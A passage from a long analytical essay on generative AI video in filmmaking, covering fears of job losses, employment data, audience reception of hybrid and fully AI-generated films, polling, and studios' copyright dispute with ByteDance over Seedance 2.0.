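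An AI service could be told to surprise its viewers, so this is not a fatal problem. But an author's surprise carries some meaning because the author chose it over the alternatives. Ned's death is easier to shrug off if the viewer can reject it and generate another version.

There is still a good case for personal films. Parents invent bedtime stories that only one child will hear, and nobody thinks the stories worthless for that reason. People enjoy home videos that would bore a stranger. MediaVillage's *When Viewers Become the Show* predicts that the first users of services like Showrunner will want amusement and something to share with friends, which is a modest and believable aim. A made-to-order film could also serve someone whose language, town or way of life never appears on screen.

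Video games are a partial counterexample to the objection about sharing. Two players can take different paths through the same game and still have plenty to discuss because they know the same world and characters. The same could be true of a film with ten endings or a set of fan-made scenes. It is much less likely with Russo's comedy, because two viewers' versions would have only Marilyn Monroe in common.

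Jain's own view of audiences also counts against made-to-order feature films. He told Rottenberg that they are moving towards things that "don't need their attention for 90 minutes". If he is right, people want short videos, and social media already selects those for each viewer from an enormous supply made by other people. A generated film would have to be better than the best of these videos, as well as more personal.

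New scenes with familiar characters have the best prospects because they are short, can be cheap to make, and build on stories that people already share. But they depend on someone else continuing to make those stories.

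## The fear that AI video will destroy film jobs

After watching the Cruise–Pitt clip, screenwriter Rhett Reese posted, "I hate to say it. It's likely over for us," according to the film news site mxdwn. He explained what he meant in later posts and an interview.

### Reese's argument

Reese expected one person at a computer would soon be able to make a film that matched a studio release. He conceded the film "will suck" if that person is no good. But he was sure that someone with Christopher Nolan's talent and taste would soon come along, and that the result would be "tremendous", according to MARS Magazine.

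He also told The New York Times that an AI screenplay would be cheaper for studios than one of his. "That's where the terror comes from," he said. He could imagine the technology "costing jobs all over the place".

Some readers took Reese's first posts as resigned, or even favourable to AI. He replied that he was "terrified" and hadn't meant to sound "cavalier or flippant". "So many people I love are facing the loss of careers they love," he wrote, adding that he was at risk himself. He told The New York Times that if he had a magic wand, he would make AI go away, at least in creative work.

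By "over", he seems to have meant the way films are made now, with a big film needing hundreds of people and many of them able to make a career of it. He didn't think films themselves were over, since he expected some of the new ones to be very good.

His argument holds if AI can do acceptable work for much less money, even if people do it better. Reese based his fear on how professional the clip looked, and he told anyone who thought it "unimpressive slop" that they had nothing to worry about. Heather Anne Campbell, who thought the Seedance clips were garbage, was not yet worried about her job. If two stuntmen had already performed the fight, as Aron Peterson's comparison suggests, the clip was weaker evidence than Reese supposed.

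Film workers could lose their jobs if lone filmmakers draw audiences away from studio films, or if studios use AI to make films with fewer people. The studios are the more immediate threat, because lone filmmakers still need weeks or months to make a feature and struggle to reach an audience.

In their 2023 strike, writers won guarantees that AI would not encroach on their credits and pay. These guarantees help writers who have been hired, but they don't require studios to order as many scripts as before.

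### More films or fewer workers

Like the optimists Jon Erwin, George Miller and Roger Avary, Reese thinks that the tools will work and that talent will still matter. If Avary is right that effects now cost a two-hundredth of what they once did, that supports Reese's fear as much as Avary's hope. Reese expects studios to respond to lower costs by hiring fewer people, while Erwin expects them to make more films.

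Albert Cheng of Amazon MGM Studios shares Erwin's view. In Masunaga's *Amazon’s AI boss on the primacy of humans in a changing Hollywood* (2026), he estimates that AI can cut a show's cost to a half or almost a fifth, and says Amazon wants to make more shows with "the same amount of money". He argues that crews may be smaller but "your job totals are actually going to be bigger" because there will be more productions and each will finish sooner.

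Suppose a studio spends $100 million on ten shows and employs 200 people on each, or 2,000 in all. If AI halves the cost and crew of each show, the studio still employs 2,000 people if it spends the savings on ten more shows, but only 1,000 if it keeps the money. On a fixed budget, total wages can rise only if the studio saves on something other than labour, such as travel or locations. They will fall if computing takes a large share of the money, as on *Hell Grind*, where it took four-fifths.

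Cheng also counts jobs rather than weeks of work. Erwin prepared and shot *The Old Stories: Moses* in four weeks. A crew member who used to spend six months on one series would have to find about six jobs of that length to earn as much.

Erwin told the Los Angeles Times, in an interview that the Miami Herald republished, that his methods are three to five times faster and cost less than 30 per cent as much. If he is right, studios would have to make more than three times as many shows just to keep spending the same amount, and people would have to want to watch them.

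Other optimists point to earlier changes in technology. Albie Hecht, a former president of film and television entertainment at Nickelodeon, told the AI On The Lot conference in May 2026 that 3D and computer graphics had created jobs despite similar fears. He said he was hiring, but advised people to learn AI quickly, "before it uses you as a tool" (Kay, 2026, *Hollywood experts weigh up opportunities and threats at AI conference*). A veteran production executive told LAist that the industry has largely stopped processing film and cutting negatives, yet "we haven't really had any reduction in jobs".

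These precedents are encouraging but only partly similar. Computer graphics created work because they gave films new kinds of images that took hundreds of artists months to make. Studios want AI generators largely because using them requires far fewer artists. The people who processed film also lost that work, even if growth in other kinds of work kept the industry's total from falling.

### Jon Erwin's 600 jobs

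Erwin has given the most specific reply to the fear. According to DoNews, he said that without AI tools *House of David* might never have started filming and could not have provided 600 jobs. TheWrap reports that at AI On The Lot he answered people worried about AI taking their jobs in Los Angeles with "What jobs?" He meant that most of the work had already left, and that cheaper filming could bring some of it back. He thinks high costs and long schedules threaten employment more than AI does.

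Erwin was probably talking about *House of David* when he mentioned the 600 people, although TheWrap gives the figure for *Moses*. The Los Angeles Times says *Moses* had a crew of just 100. Moore (2026), in a post on X about the same talk, attached the figure to an earlier post about *House of David*, and DoNews says *House of David* employs about 600 people a year. The figure could mean 600 steady jobs or everyone who worked on the series at some point in the year, perhaps including extras hired for a day. It's also unclear how many of them worked in Los Angeles, since the crew shot the first season in Greece.

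The claim that AI made the series possible is weak for the first season, when AI supplied fewer than a tenth of the effects shots. It is stronger for the second, because Erwin said he lacked the budget to film some of the battles and settings practically, according to TheWrap. But without AI he might still have made a second season with smaller battles.

*Moses* is a better example of a show that would not have existed without AI. Ben Kingsley had only a short gap before his next commitment, and a project like this would previously have taken six months to prepare. But *Moses* provided much less work. Even if all 100 people had worked the full four weeks, the total before post-production would be 400 weeks of work, about what eight people do in a year.

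The number of jobs AI created depends on what would have happened without it. Amazon might have spent the money on another series, or Erwin might have followed the advice he says he received, to "come up with a smaller idea", and hired people for that. If the alternative had employed 500 people, AI added 100 jobs rather than 600, and if it had employed 700, AI eliminated 100.

Erwin rejects this kind of comparison. When the Los Angeles Times asked about the extras whom AI had replaced in *Moses*, he said the series "would have never been made otherwise". That is a fair answer about the extras, who would not have worked on a series that didn't exist, but it doesn't account for what else Amazon might have made with the money.

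AI may have either reduced or increased spending on Doug Liman's *Bitcoin*, depending on whether the film would have been made without it. Its producer, Ryan Kavanaugh, told the conference that AI had cut the budget from $150 million to $70 million. If someone would have paid for the $150 million version, AI removed $80 million of spending, some of which would have gone to crew and effects artists. Otherwise, it added $70 million. Kavanaugh has also given much higher figures for the conventional cost, so the size of the possible loss is uncertain.

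Bringing work back to Los Angeles is also different from creating it. When *House of David* moved some filming from Greece to an LED stage in California, Californian crews gained work that Greek crews might otherwise have had. Cheng says that AI productions "don't need to go to London", and Amazon has asked whether California could extend its production subsidies to AI-assisted filming. That might be good policy for California, but it could take work from British film crews.

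### Film employment since 2022

By spring 2026, US employment in film and video production had fallen about 30 per cent from its late-2022 peak, according to Labor Department data reported by The Wall Street Journal and cited in Hoodline's *Jon Erwin Says AI Can Save Hollywood Jobs in L.A.* (2026). A broader category, motion pictures and sound recording, lost 3,600 jobs in June 2026, or about 1 per cent, leaving 321,700, according to Manfredi's *Film and Sound Recording Industries Shed 3,600 Jobs in June* (2026). A single month's change can easily reverse.

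Payrolls in the wider US economy grew by 885,000 in the year to October 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Payroll employment increased by 885,000 from October 2025 to October 2026*.

According to an article from Duke University, Los Angeles County has lost more than a quarter of its film and television jobs since 2022, and its production jobs fell by over 35 per cent between October 2022 and February 2026. *LA Film Industry Faces Crisis* (Hall, 2026) cites a county analysis that puts the loss of entertainment jobs since 2022 at 36 per cent. The analysis also found that production of films for cinemas in the county fell by 52 per cent between 2019 and 2025.

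The dates are strong evidence that AI video did not cause most of the job losses. ByteDance released Seedance 2.0 in February 2026, after production jobs had already fallen by 35 per cent. Longreads (2025) notes that by August 2025 Wired was reporting a 40 per cent drop in US film and television production since 2022. Earlier video generators existed, but few big productions used them. *House of David* stood out in 2025 for using AI in even a small share of its effects shots.

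Film employment peaked at almost exactly the time that OpenAI released ChatGPT, in November 2022, but the timing doesn't establish that AI caused the decline. *Creative Industries Have Been Eviscerated by AI, Data Shows* (Wilkins, 2026) reports an analysis that found a loss of 200,000 US creative and media jobs since that release. The count may be right, but a chatbot that wrote text could not replace a camera crew. *ChatGPT and Tech Jobs* (Cloud Y, 2026) argues that official payroll figures do not support blaming ChatGPT for job losses in the information sector, which includes film in US statistics.

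### Causes older than AI video

The 2022 peak was unusually high. Streaming services had spent heavily on new series to win subscribers, then cut back as investors began to demand profits. The writers' and actors' strikes of 2023 halted much of Hollywood's scripted production for months, and wildfires hit Los Angeles in January 2025. In *How Hollywood Stopped Making Movies in Hollywood*, Parris (2026) says the strikes and fires intensified fears that production was moving overseas.

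A report commissioned by several Hollywood unions supports those fears. According to the Labor Heritage Foundation's *Hollywood Unions Warn U.S. Film & TV Production Is On The Brink*, the share of major US studios' films shot at least partly in the United States has fallen from 66 to 54 per cent, and the share of television episodes from 96 to 70 per cent.

Films shot at least partly in the United States used to employ 72 per cent of the cast and crew on major studio films, but now employ 43 per cent. This share fell much more than the share of films shot there, so the productions that left were probably the ones that employed the most people. These are also the expensive films that AI's supporters hope to make on a Californian soundstage.

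Figures from FilmLA, the nonprofit that coordinates filming permits in the Los Angeles area, also suggest other causes. Fuster (2026) reports in *Los Angeles On-Location Production Sinks 12% Despite New Tax Credits* that on-location filming fell by 12 per cent in the second quarter of 2026, mainly because reality television continued to leave, while dramas stayed. Reality shows depend on filming real people and use few expensive effects, so AI video is unlikely to explain the decline.

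Location filming in Los Angeles fell by another 4.8 per cent in the third quarter, to 4,171 shoot days, despite a sharp increase in productions with Californian tax credits, according to MyNewsLA's *On-Location Filming in LA Drops 4.8%* (2026). Fuster's *Los Angeles On-Location Filming Drops Again by 4.8% in Q3* (2026) reports that production spending was also falling internationally.

FilmLA's location figures are a poor test of Erwin's promise because they would exclude a series like *Moses*, which was filmed entirely in a studio. Employment figures should include soundstage work, and they showed no recovery by June. But only a few productions were using his method, too few to make much difference to a national total yet.

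Linehan (2026) notes in *Of course Hollywood is dying. It’s been dying for nearly 80 years* that box office revenues were at record levels in August 2026. But good ticket sales do little to help a camera operator in Los Angeles if the studio films in another country. Hall reports that a studio merger also put more jobs in the county at risk.

### Where AI is already replacing work

Some people could still be losing their jobs to AI without much effect on the total number of jobs. Kay reports that people in the industry already understood AI to be affecting animation jobs, though the article gives no number.

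Studios' job advertisements suggest which jobs AI will affect next. A newspaper's study of them found that Disney, Netflix and Amazon were building AI processes for visual effects, animation, sound and dubbing, according to Slashdot. None of the advertised jobs involved creating AI to write scripts or act. This is mildly reassuring for Reese, but a producer can try out an AI screenplay with an ordinary chatbot subscription, without first hiring anyone.

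The advertisements also show that AI creates some jobs. But Disney was looking for researchers with PhDs in computer graphics and AI, and an animator who loses work can't easily qualify for those jobs.

In visual effects, AI sometimes does work that no one would otherwise have paid for. The Chinese television comedy *Xiaocheng Liangfang* has a scene with a seal lying on a bed. Quan Hongkun, whose company worked on the series, said the seal would have taken about six months with conventional computer graphics, and that an ordinary television drama was unlikely to attempt it. Seedance 2.5 cut more than ten stages of work to two or three. If he is right, no effects artist lost a job because AI was used for the seal. The comments come from a livestream about Seedance that DoNews reported, so the savings need independent confirmation.

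AI also does more routine work. About 30 per cent of post-production on *Zaochun Qinglang* involved AI, including the views outside car windows and buildings in the background. Television dramas often need such shots, so AI is much more likely to have taken work from people here.

Lu Beike, a director who described the production, said teams now try to hold back part of the effects budget until late in the process, because a better model may come out by then. This probably means that effects companies get orders later and find it harder to know how many people to employ.

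The clearest job losses are in Chinese microdramas. Ang reports that film studios in Hengdian, a town known as "China's Hollywood", stood empty in October 2026 as producers turned to AI. Chris Shaw, who heads a film school in Singapore, told Ang that there had been "a lot of redundancies in China" and that many actors and studios had "suddenly disappeared". Ang doesn't say how many jobs were lost.

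China is a serious counterexample to Cheng's argument. AI made dramas extremely cheap to produce and companies released huge numbers of them, but actors and studios still lost work. One reason is that AI generated all the pictures in many of these dramas, so more titles did not mean more filming. Erwin's hybrid films, by contrast, still need actors and a crew. Microdramas are also made quickly for phones, and audiences may expect much more from a film with famous actors. But if US studios mostly made fully generated films, releasing more of them would do little for people who work on set.

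Before the current tools existed, a supporter of AI in Hollywood wrote in Fortune (June 2024) that it "will eliminate jobs" but would also create new types of work and original projects that the established studios would not make. Both had happened by December 2026. Actors in Hengdian had lost work, while *Bitcoin* employed 55 AI artists and *Young Washington* five. However, it was safe to predict that AI would both create and destroy jobs, and the prediction is compatible with either Reese's view or Erwin's.

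## Whether AI films are good and whether people want them

Heather Anne Campbell, the *Rick and Morty* writer, neither feared the Seedance clips nor saw an opportunity in them. She told The New York Times that people were reacting to "the circus that came to town and is showing off". She called the tools "averaging machines", presumably meaning that they reproduce what is typical. A generator learns from a huge number of existing videos which images and sounds usually go together. If a prompt asks only for two stars fighting on a roof, the tool has to supply the light, the music and every blow, and the result will probably be familiar.

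That criticism applies much more to a clip made from a two-line prompt than to *Hell Grind*, whose makers wrote very long prompts and rejected most of their clips. The result depends less on what the tool tends to produce when a filmmaker specifies more and rejects more.

Campbell also argued that nobody ever made the greatest art quickly or impersonally. The point about speed is doubtful, since William Faulkner said he wrote *As I Lay Dying* in six weeks. The point about impersonality is stronger, since it is hard to think of a great film that expresses no one's view. But a generated film can be personal, as when Ash Koosha made *Dreams of Violets* about killings in the country he had left.

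Simu Liu, who starred in Marvel's martial arts film *Shang-Chi*, wrote that anyone who had ever watched a martial arts film would know the Cruise–Pitt clip was "absolutely dogsh*t", according to *AI behind viral Tom Cruise clip denounced for "massive" copyright infringement* (Tilly, 2026). He didn't say what was wrong with it, but he probably paid more attention to the choreography than Rhett Reese, who had noticed how professional the clip looked. If two stuntmen performed the moves first, as Aron Peterson believes, Liu was partly criticising their work, or what the generator had done to it.

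Filmmakers who use AI reply that the person matters more than the tool. Steven Soderbergh judges a tool by whether it improves the finished film, according to Film Pro. In *AI didn’t ruin these films. It made them possible* (2026), Bloomberg columnist Catherine Thorbecke writes that she went to an AI film festival expecting slop and was surprised by how much humanity she saw on screen.

Jeffrey Katzenberg, who co-founded DreamWorks, thinks the tools have improved. He said AI output was "slop" until very recently, according to TechRadar's *‘There is nothing like human’*. He was launching an AI studio at the time, so he had a reason to say it had improved.

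The filmmakers' reply is reasonable but hard to test, because a supporter of AI can blame any bad film on its director. A good director may also have to work around the tool's weaknesses. Released films are better evidence than either side's general claims.

### How people received hybrid films

Jon Erwin's *Young Washington* is a useful test because it had a wide release and Erwin talked openly about its AI shots. The film cost $20 million and took $19.4 million in its first weekend in the United States and Canada, against forecasts of about $15 million. By November it had taken about $47 million. Cinemas keep roughly half of ticket sales, so the distributor's share probably just covered the production budget, not counting advertising. That is a modest success, and Erwin announced a sequel soon after the opening.

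Audiences liked the film more than critics did. On Rotten Tomatoes, 59 per cent of 59 reviews were positive, while opening-night audiences polled by CinemaScore gave the film an average grade of A.

The takings for *Young Washington* may overstate how many people wanted to see it. Angel Studios, the distributor, ends its films by asking viewers to buy tickets for other people, and TheWrap's *‘Young Washington’ Review* objects that no one may ever use those tickets. Donated tickets add to the takings but are weak evidence that anyone wanted to watch the film. CinemaScore avoids this problem by polling people who turned up, but a patriotic film from a studio with a religious following mostly attracts people who expect to like it.

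Several critics disliked the AI in Angel's George Washington film. Awards Radar (2026) called the battle scenes "decent enough" but said that "very noticeable generative AI" spoiled them. Robert Kojder of the film site Flickering Myth called the AI "unmistakable" and "hideous", according to NetFM's *George Washington Biopic Slammed for Reportedly Using AI by Viewers and Critics*. The Next Move's *Angel's George Washington Movie Is Boring* complained that the film relied heavily on AI for its battles and establishing shots, wide views that show where a scene takes place.

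But TheWrap, which disliked much else about the film, called it "undeniably" decent-looking, found the sets and costumes convincing, and did not mention AI. Another reviewer praised the icy river scene, which also uses AI, for making the cold feel real.

The same technique annoyed some critics when it was used for the battles but impressed another when it was used for the river. Publicity may also have contributed to the complaints. Erwin had discussed his use of AI for more than a year, and a critic who knows that a film contains about 100 AI shots is likely to look for them.

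Nick Rampe, a 22-year-old graduate from Nashville, says he noticed AI without being warned about it. He was watching Eli Roth's horror film *Ice Cream Man* in August 2026 when it switched to an animated segment that looked wrong to him. He told Roger Cheng (2026), for *Hollywood Is in Love With AI*, that the images were "somehow both repetitive and different every time". Roth admitted using AI in some scenes and faced harsh criticism on social media. Rampe's account shows that some viewers can detect AI and dislike it on sight, but it doesn't show how common they are, because viewers who noticed nothing had no reason to talk to a reporter.

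Soderbergh believed the AI images had improved his documentary about John Lennon, but Stereogum's *Of Course Grimes Is In The First AI Film To Screen* (2026) says the documentary "got viciously panned at Cannes". Stereogum is openly hostile to AI films, and the critics may have had other reasons for disliking the documentary, since only about ten minutes of it came from AI.

Ben Affleck has avoided this kind of scrutiny by giving fewer details. He said he used AI for "lots of things" in Netflix's crime thriller *Animals*, released on 9 October 2026. He was "a little bit hesitant" to say which, because he thinks films should create an illusion of reality. Many of the film's viewers have probably seen AI images without knowing it.

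### How people received fully generated films

The television manufacturer TCL made AI films before the current tools existed. 404 Media's *I Went to the Premiere of the First Commercially Streaming AI-Generated Movies* describes five shorts that TCL made for its free streaming service, probably in late 2024. AI supplied most of the images, though two of the films relied on real men, an actor and a mountaineer. People wrote the scripts, composed the music and provided the voices. More than 50 animators, editors, artists and researchers worked on the films.

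The reporter found the films technically impressive but bad. The characters had "dead eyes", their lips did not match their words, and rooms changed between shots. Chen Tang, who directed one of them, said his team avoided wallpaper because it would not stay the same. The team also used many close-ups and shots of people's backs. Chris Regina, TCL's chief content officer for North America, replied that major live-action films contain just as many continuity errors and that AI errors are probably easier to correct.

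Better tools have since reduced most of these faults. They would not have fixed the script of the superhero film *Project Nexus*, which a person wrote and whose plot the reporter couldn't follow. TCL's experience supports the filmmakers' claim that the script matters, but it also shows that human scripts and dozens of staff could not make up for characters who looked lifeless.

Viewing figures for the shorts would be weak evidence of demand. A TCL executive told the premiere audience that half of the service's users "don't even change the channel". A company that sells advertising on a free channel can make money from a film even if no one chose to watch it.

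In April 2026, Landymore wrote that AI was "nowhere near good enough to generate entire movies" and linked to a report about an AI film pulled from AMC, a large American cinema chain. The withdrawal is weak evidence for that claim, since a chain may drop a film because of bad publicity rather than poor quality. It also doesn't show that audiences rejected the film, since people who never saw it had no chance to judge it.

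China's first fully AI-generated feature in cinemas, *Sanxingdui: Future Past*, drew a small audience. The film, from the established producer Bona Film Group, follows an archaeologist who must save a future world that AI has enslaved. Ganglani (2026), in *China's first AI-generated film to get a theatrical release flops*, reports that it cost $1.5 million and had taken about $180,000 by 26 October. That is 12 per cent of its budget, before cinemas take their share. At 40 yuan (about $6) a ticket, roughly 30,000 people saw it.

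Jiang Defu, Bona's chief operating officer, acknowledged the lukewarm reception but defended the film as an important experiment. Reactions online were mixed. One user wrote that the film had "totally traumatized me", while another was pleased that AI films are so cheap and allow complete freedom in storytelling. The second user was praising the way such films can be made more than this film itself.

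Stanley Rosen, a specialist in Chinese film at the University of Southern California, told Ganglani that the Chinese public accepts AI in short films but is "highly skeptical" about it in major features. He doubts people will go to a cinema for an AI film unless it matches a hit like *Avatar* or *Nezha 2*, and thinks such films may do better on streaming.

His explanation is plausible, because a viewer can abandon a free episode on a phone after ten seconds, while a cinema trip takes an evening and costs money. But one flop isn't enough to confirm it, since many conventional films also fail, and *Sanxingdui* may have had a weak story, little advertising or few screens. Companies can afford to release many unpopular AI microdramas at $3,000 each, so the huge number on Chinese phones doesn't prove that viewers like them.

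### What people tell pollsters

The most detailed survey is YouGov's *AI and Filmmaking* (2025), which asked whether various uses of AI were acceptable "when making a movie". Some respondents were unsure. YouGov questioned 1,106 adult US citizens online from 2 to 5 October 2025 and weighted the answers to represent the population. The margin of error was 4 percentage points.

| Use of AI | Acceptable | Unacceptable | A similar case |
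|---|---|---|---|
| Generating visual effects | 61% | 21% | The river in *Young Washington* |
| Making an actor look younger | 38% | 40% | Ben Kingsley in *The Old Stories: Moses* |
| Generating all visuals and sound from a human script | 33% | 42% | *Hell Grind* |
| Writing the script | 25% | 57% | The AI screenplays that Reese feared |
| Making a whole film without human actors or writers | 18% | 63% | Joe Russo's made-to-order comedy |
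| Replacing all actors with AI characters | 11% | 75% | Most fully generated films |

Americans find Erwin's approach much more acceptable than a fully generated film, and they seem to care more about who writes and acts than about who draws the scenery. The wording also affected their answers. A film without human actors was acceptable to 18 per cent, but only 11 per cent accepted "replacing" actors, even though a film without human actors has in effect replaced them all. The word "replacing" probably made people think of actors losing their jobs.

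YouGov asked only one question about people's interest in watching. Fifty-three per cent said they would be less interested in a live-action film if it included an AI-generated character, 6 per cent said they would be more interested, and 26 per cent said it would make no difference.

Young adults were the most critical. Only 49 per cent of those under 30 accepted AI visual effects, compared with 74 per cent of those aged 65 or over. Sixty-one per cent of the younger group thought they would recognise an AI character, compared with 22 per cent of the oldest, but YouGov did not test whether respondents could.

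More than a year later, the research firm NRG asked similar questions for TheWrap. Film Pro's *Generation Z Against “AI Slop”*, a Russian summary that gives no sample size, reports that nearly two-thirds of Generation Z (born roughly 1997 to 2012) found it unacceptable to create main characters with AI. But 39 per cent had some interest in films with AI elements, a higher share than in the two previous generations.

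These findings are compatible because a young person can disapprove of AI in films for threatening jobs and still be curious about the result, while an older person may not object to it but have no wish to watch. Luminate's *U.S. Consumers Are Most Uncomfortable With AI Actors and Screenplays* similarly found that older Americans were the least interested in watching films and series written by AI, even though in YouGov's survey they were less likely than the young to call AI scriptwriting unacceptable.

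Luminate also found that interest in AI-written films and series fell in every generation between May and November 2025. The tools improved over those months, so better technology does not necessarily increase interest. But Luminate and YouGov both finished their surveys before Seedance 2.0 came out, and many respondents may have been thinking of much cruder images.

People are especially doubtful about AI acting. In another NRG survey, 56 per cent said AI actors would never be as good as human ones, and 7 per cent said they already were, according to TheWrap.

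The opinions of young adults matter a lot to cinemas. Advanced Television's *Gen Z reshaping the modern box office* (2026) cites figures for early 2026 from the research firm Ampere Analysis, which show that 61 per cent of US internet users aged 18 to 24 had been to the cinema in the previous six months, compared with 52 per cent of all users. They were also more likely to watch something because of talk on social media (30 per cent, compared with 19 per cent). A backlash like the one against Roth therefore spreads among the people most likely to buy tickets.

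### Why surveys, ratings and ticket sales can disagree

Survey respondents are usually judging AI films in general, with no trailer, story or star to consider, and may imagine the worst AI clip they have seen on their phone. Their answers are good for predicting which uses of AI will provoke complaints, but they don't reliably predict whether someone will see a particular film.

A cheap film can make money even if most people disapprove of it. Suppose *Hell Grind* cost $500,000 and its makers received $5.50 from each ticket. They would need to sell about 91,000 tickets to break even. Far more Americans than that belong to the 18 per cent who accept a film without human actors or writers, but paying to reach them is difficult.

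An experiment can separate the quality of a clip from people's feelings about AI. Researchers show the same clip to two randomly chosen groups and tell only one of them that AI made it. If the uninformed group gives it an average of 7 out of 10 and the informed group gives it 6, the label lowered the rating by one point. To find out whether AI clips are as good as filmed ones, the researchers would also need to show comparable filmed clips without labels.

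Voters on Arena ranked Seedance 2.0 first among AI video generators, but they compared AI clips only with each other. Their votes don't measure whether people would rather watch a film with actors.

Even a careful experiment would leave out much of what matters in a cinema. People may rate a 15-second clip highly and still be bored by 90 minutes in the same style. They may also enjoy a film but disapprove of how it was made.

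Ticket sales measure what people will pay for, but they depend on the story, cast, advertising and number of screens as well as any effect of AI. *Young Washington* had well-known actors, a national anniversary and a distributor with loyal supporters. *Sanxingdui* differed from it in almost every respect, including the country, so the difference in their ticket sales doesn't measure how much AI helped or harmed either film. Short films such as *On This Day… 1776* usually have no ticket sales.

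Whether filmmakers disclose their use of AI affects all three measures. Someone who told YouGov that an AI character would put them off could watch *Animals* without knowing what AI had contributed. Studios therefore have a reason to keep quiet about AI in hybrid films, though Roth's experience suggests that viewers may be angrier if they find out for themselves. The makers of a fully generated film can hardly hide the AI, and they often promote the film mainly on its novelty.

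### Young directors who reached audiences without AI

Three directors from YouTube had large successes with ordinary cameras and actors while AI companies were promising to open filmmaking to outsiders. Fortune's *Meet the YouTubers remaking Hollywood* (2026) reports that Curry Barker, 26, made the horror film *Obsession* for $750,000. *How Hollywood's youngest filmmakers are exposing Gen Z's real problem with AI* (Litman, 2026) reports that it later passed $300 million worldwide. *Obsession* cost half as much to make as *Sanxingdui* and earned about 400 times its production cost.

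Kane Parsons, 20, turned his online videos about an internet legend into *Backrooms*, which earned more than $270 million. Mark Fischbach, known as Markiplier, made *Iron Lung* for less than $5 million and distributed it himself. It earned more than $50 million.

Each of them had an audience before making a feature for cinemas. Fischbach has more than 38 million YouTube subscribers, and if one in ten bought a $13 ticket, those sales alone would bring in nearly $50 million. Mike De Luca, who co-chairs Warner Bros.' film division, said such directors get so many viewer comments along the way that "they've had a billion test screenings". An AI generator lowers the cost of images for a lone filmmaker but doesn't provide this experience or following.

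Parsons is the kind of person George Miller had in mind when he spoke of children making films without raising money. He taught himself visual effects with Blender, a free 3D program, on what he called "a fairly crummy laptop". Yet he told Variety that he would probably make generative AI "disappear forever" if he could. He gets no creative enjoyment from it and said using it "defeats the purpose entirely for me".

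These successes weaken the claim that newcomers need AI, but they don't show that cheap live-action films usually succeed. Far more YouTubers must have made films that few people saw. Barker also needed a production company to pay for *Obsession* and a distributor that could afford to buy it for $15 million and advertise it. All three films are horror, which can work with a few rooms and a small cast. Roger Avary's war epic could not be made that way, and Koosha could not have sent a small crew to film in Tehran.

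Zack London, who runs Gossip Goblin, a YouTube channel of AI videos, directed the AI film *Gods Don't Give Gifts*. Roger Cheng (2026) reports in *AI Film 'Gods Don't Give Gifts' Hopes to Tap YouTube Following* that the film's backers are counting on London's YouTube viewers and on the musician Grimes, who appears in it. About 31 people made the film, according to Inquisitr. It consists of short episodes set on a dying Earth, including a fight to the death between a man and a mollusc. Short episodes suit AI video because a character has to look the same for only a few minutes.

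The first reviews of *Gods Don't Give Gifts* were mixed, according to *First Theatrical AI Movie 'Gods Don't Give Gifts' Just Premiered* (Camp, 2026). The film opened in Los Angeles on 4 December for a qualifying run, a short release to make a film eligible for awards, although the Academy had already excluded it from the animated feature category. Large cinema chains will show it from late January 2027, according to *Gods Don't Give Gifts* (Brooks, 2026). Until then, its ticket sales can't show how many of London's viewers will pay to see an AI film in a cinema.

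## Whose permission AI filmmakers need

Ruairí Robinson could post the 15-second Cruise–Pitt clip without asking anyone, because X doesn't check who owns the rights to a video before it goes up. For cinema films, distributors usually ask for documents proving that the producer owns or has licensed everything in the film, and for insurance against claims that something was used without permission. An unlicensed face can therefore make a feature impossible to sell.

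A filmmaker who uses AI may need permission from the owners of the films used to train the tool, the owner of any existing character, and any actor the audience would recognise. Buyers also want to know that the filmmaker owns the result, which is uncertain when AI generated the pictures.

### The studios' demands

The Motion Picture Association (MPA), which represents the major US studios, objected to Seedance 2.0 on 12 February 2026, the day of its official launch. SAG-AFTRA, the performers' union, objected a day later. In a statement to TechRadar (*'This is unacceptable'*, 2026), the union condemned "the unauthorized use of our members' voices and likenesses" and said that Seedance disregarded "basic principles of consent".

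Disney, Paramount, Warner Bros., Netflix and Sony each sent ByteDance a cease-and-desist letter, which has no legal force by itself but often precedes a lawsuit. Disney accused ByteDance of supplying Seedance with a "pirated library" of Disney characters, according to The New York Times. The MPA sent its own letter on 20 February, its first to a major AI company, according to Axios' *Motion Picture Association sends cease-and-desist letter to ByteDance over Seedance 2.0*. It gave ByteDance a week to list in writing the steps it had taken.

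ByteDance had already promised to prevent unauthorised use "by users", but the MPA rejected the idea that users were to blame and called the infringement a "feature, not a bug". In *Hollywood studios escalate dispute over ByteDance's 'pervasive copyright infringement'*, Davies quotes the MPA's reply that "it is ByteDance itself that trained its model" on the studios' works without their consent.

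This disagreement matters in US law because a company is liable for its users' infringement only in some circumstances. In March the Supreme Court narrowed those circumstances for internet providers. Midjourney, an AI image company that Disney, Warner Bros. and NBCUniversal are suing, has cited the ruling to try to limit their case, according to Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case*. The studios replied in August that the ruling still lets them sue a company for intentionally promoting infringement. The studios would avoid much of this dispute if they could show that Midjourney itself did the copying.

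The studios had been much gentler with OpenAI, mostly pressing it in private over its Sora app. TheWrap suggests that ByteDance was an easier target because TikTok competes with films for people's time, and that the studios wanted to be seen defending performers before that year's labour negotiations. They did not oppose AI video in general. Disney had agreed in December to license characters to OpenAI, and Netflix says it has used generative AI in roughly 300 releases, according to eWeek's *ByteDance, MPA Reach AI Copyright Agreement After Seedance Backlash* (2026).

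### The August agreement

US senators Marsha Blackburn and Peter Welch called ByteDance's promises "a delay tactic" and told the company to shut the model down immediately. Blackburn's office published their letter in *Blackburn, Welch Call on ByteDance to Shut Down 'Seedance 2.0'*. ByteDance kept the model running and added filters and an invisible watermark to the videos, but *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership* found it unclear whether the safeguards in CapCut applied to people who used the model through other companies.

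On 17 August, ByteDance and the MPA signed a memorandum of understanding on copyright safeguards for Seedance and the image generator Seedream, according to Business Standard's *China's ByteDance signs AI copyright pact with Hollywood trade group* (2026). John Rogovin, the ByteDance lawyer to whom the MPA addressed its February letter, called the memorandum "an important framework for continued collaboration" in a statement reproduced in Piracy Monitor's *Motion Picture Assn and Bytedance strike MOU for IP protection guidelines* (2026).

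Neither side has published the safeguards, so outsiders can't tell, for instance, whether the filters block only the name "Darth Vader" or also a description of a tall man in a black helmet and cape. The Next Web's *ByteDance signs a copyright pact with Hollywood's MPA* calls the agreement "a truce, not a settlement", since it isn't a licence and apparently brings the studios no payment.

No major studio had apparently sued ByteDance over Seedance by December 2026, so the studios' accusations against it remained untested in court.

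### Permission to train on films

Training a video model involves copying an enormous number of videos. ByteDance has not disclosed which ones it used for Seedance 2.0. The August agreement deals mainly with what the model produces, and a filter that stops it from generating Iron Man doesn't show which training data enabled it to generate him.

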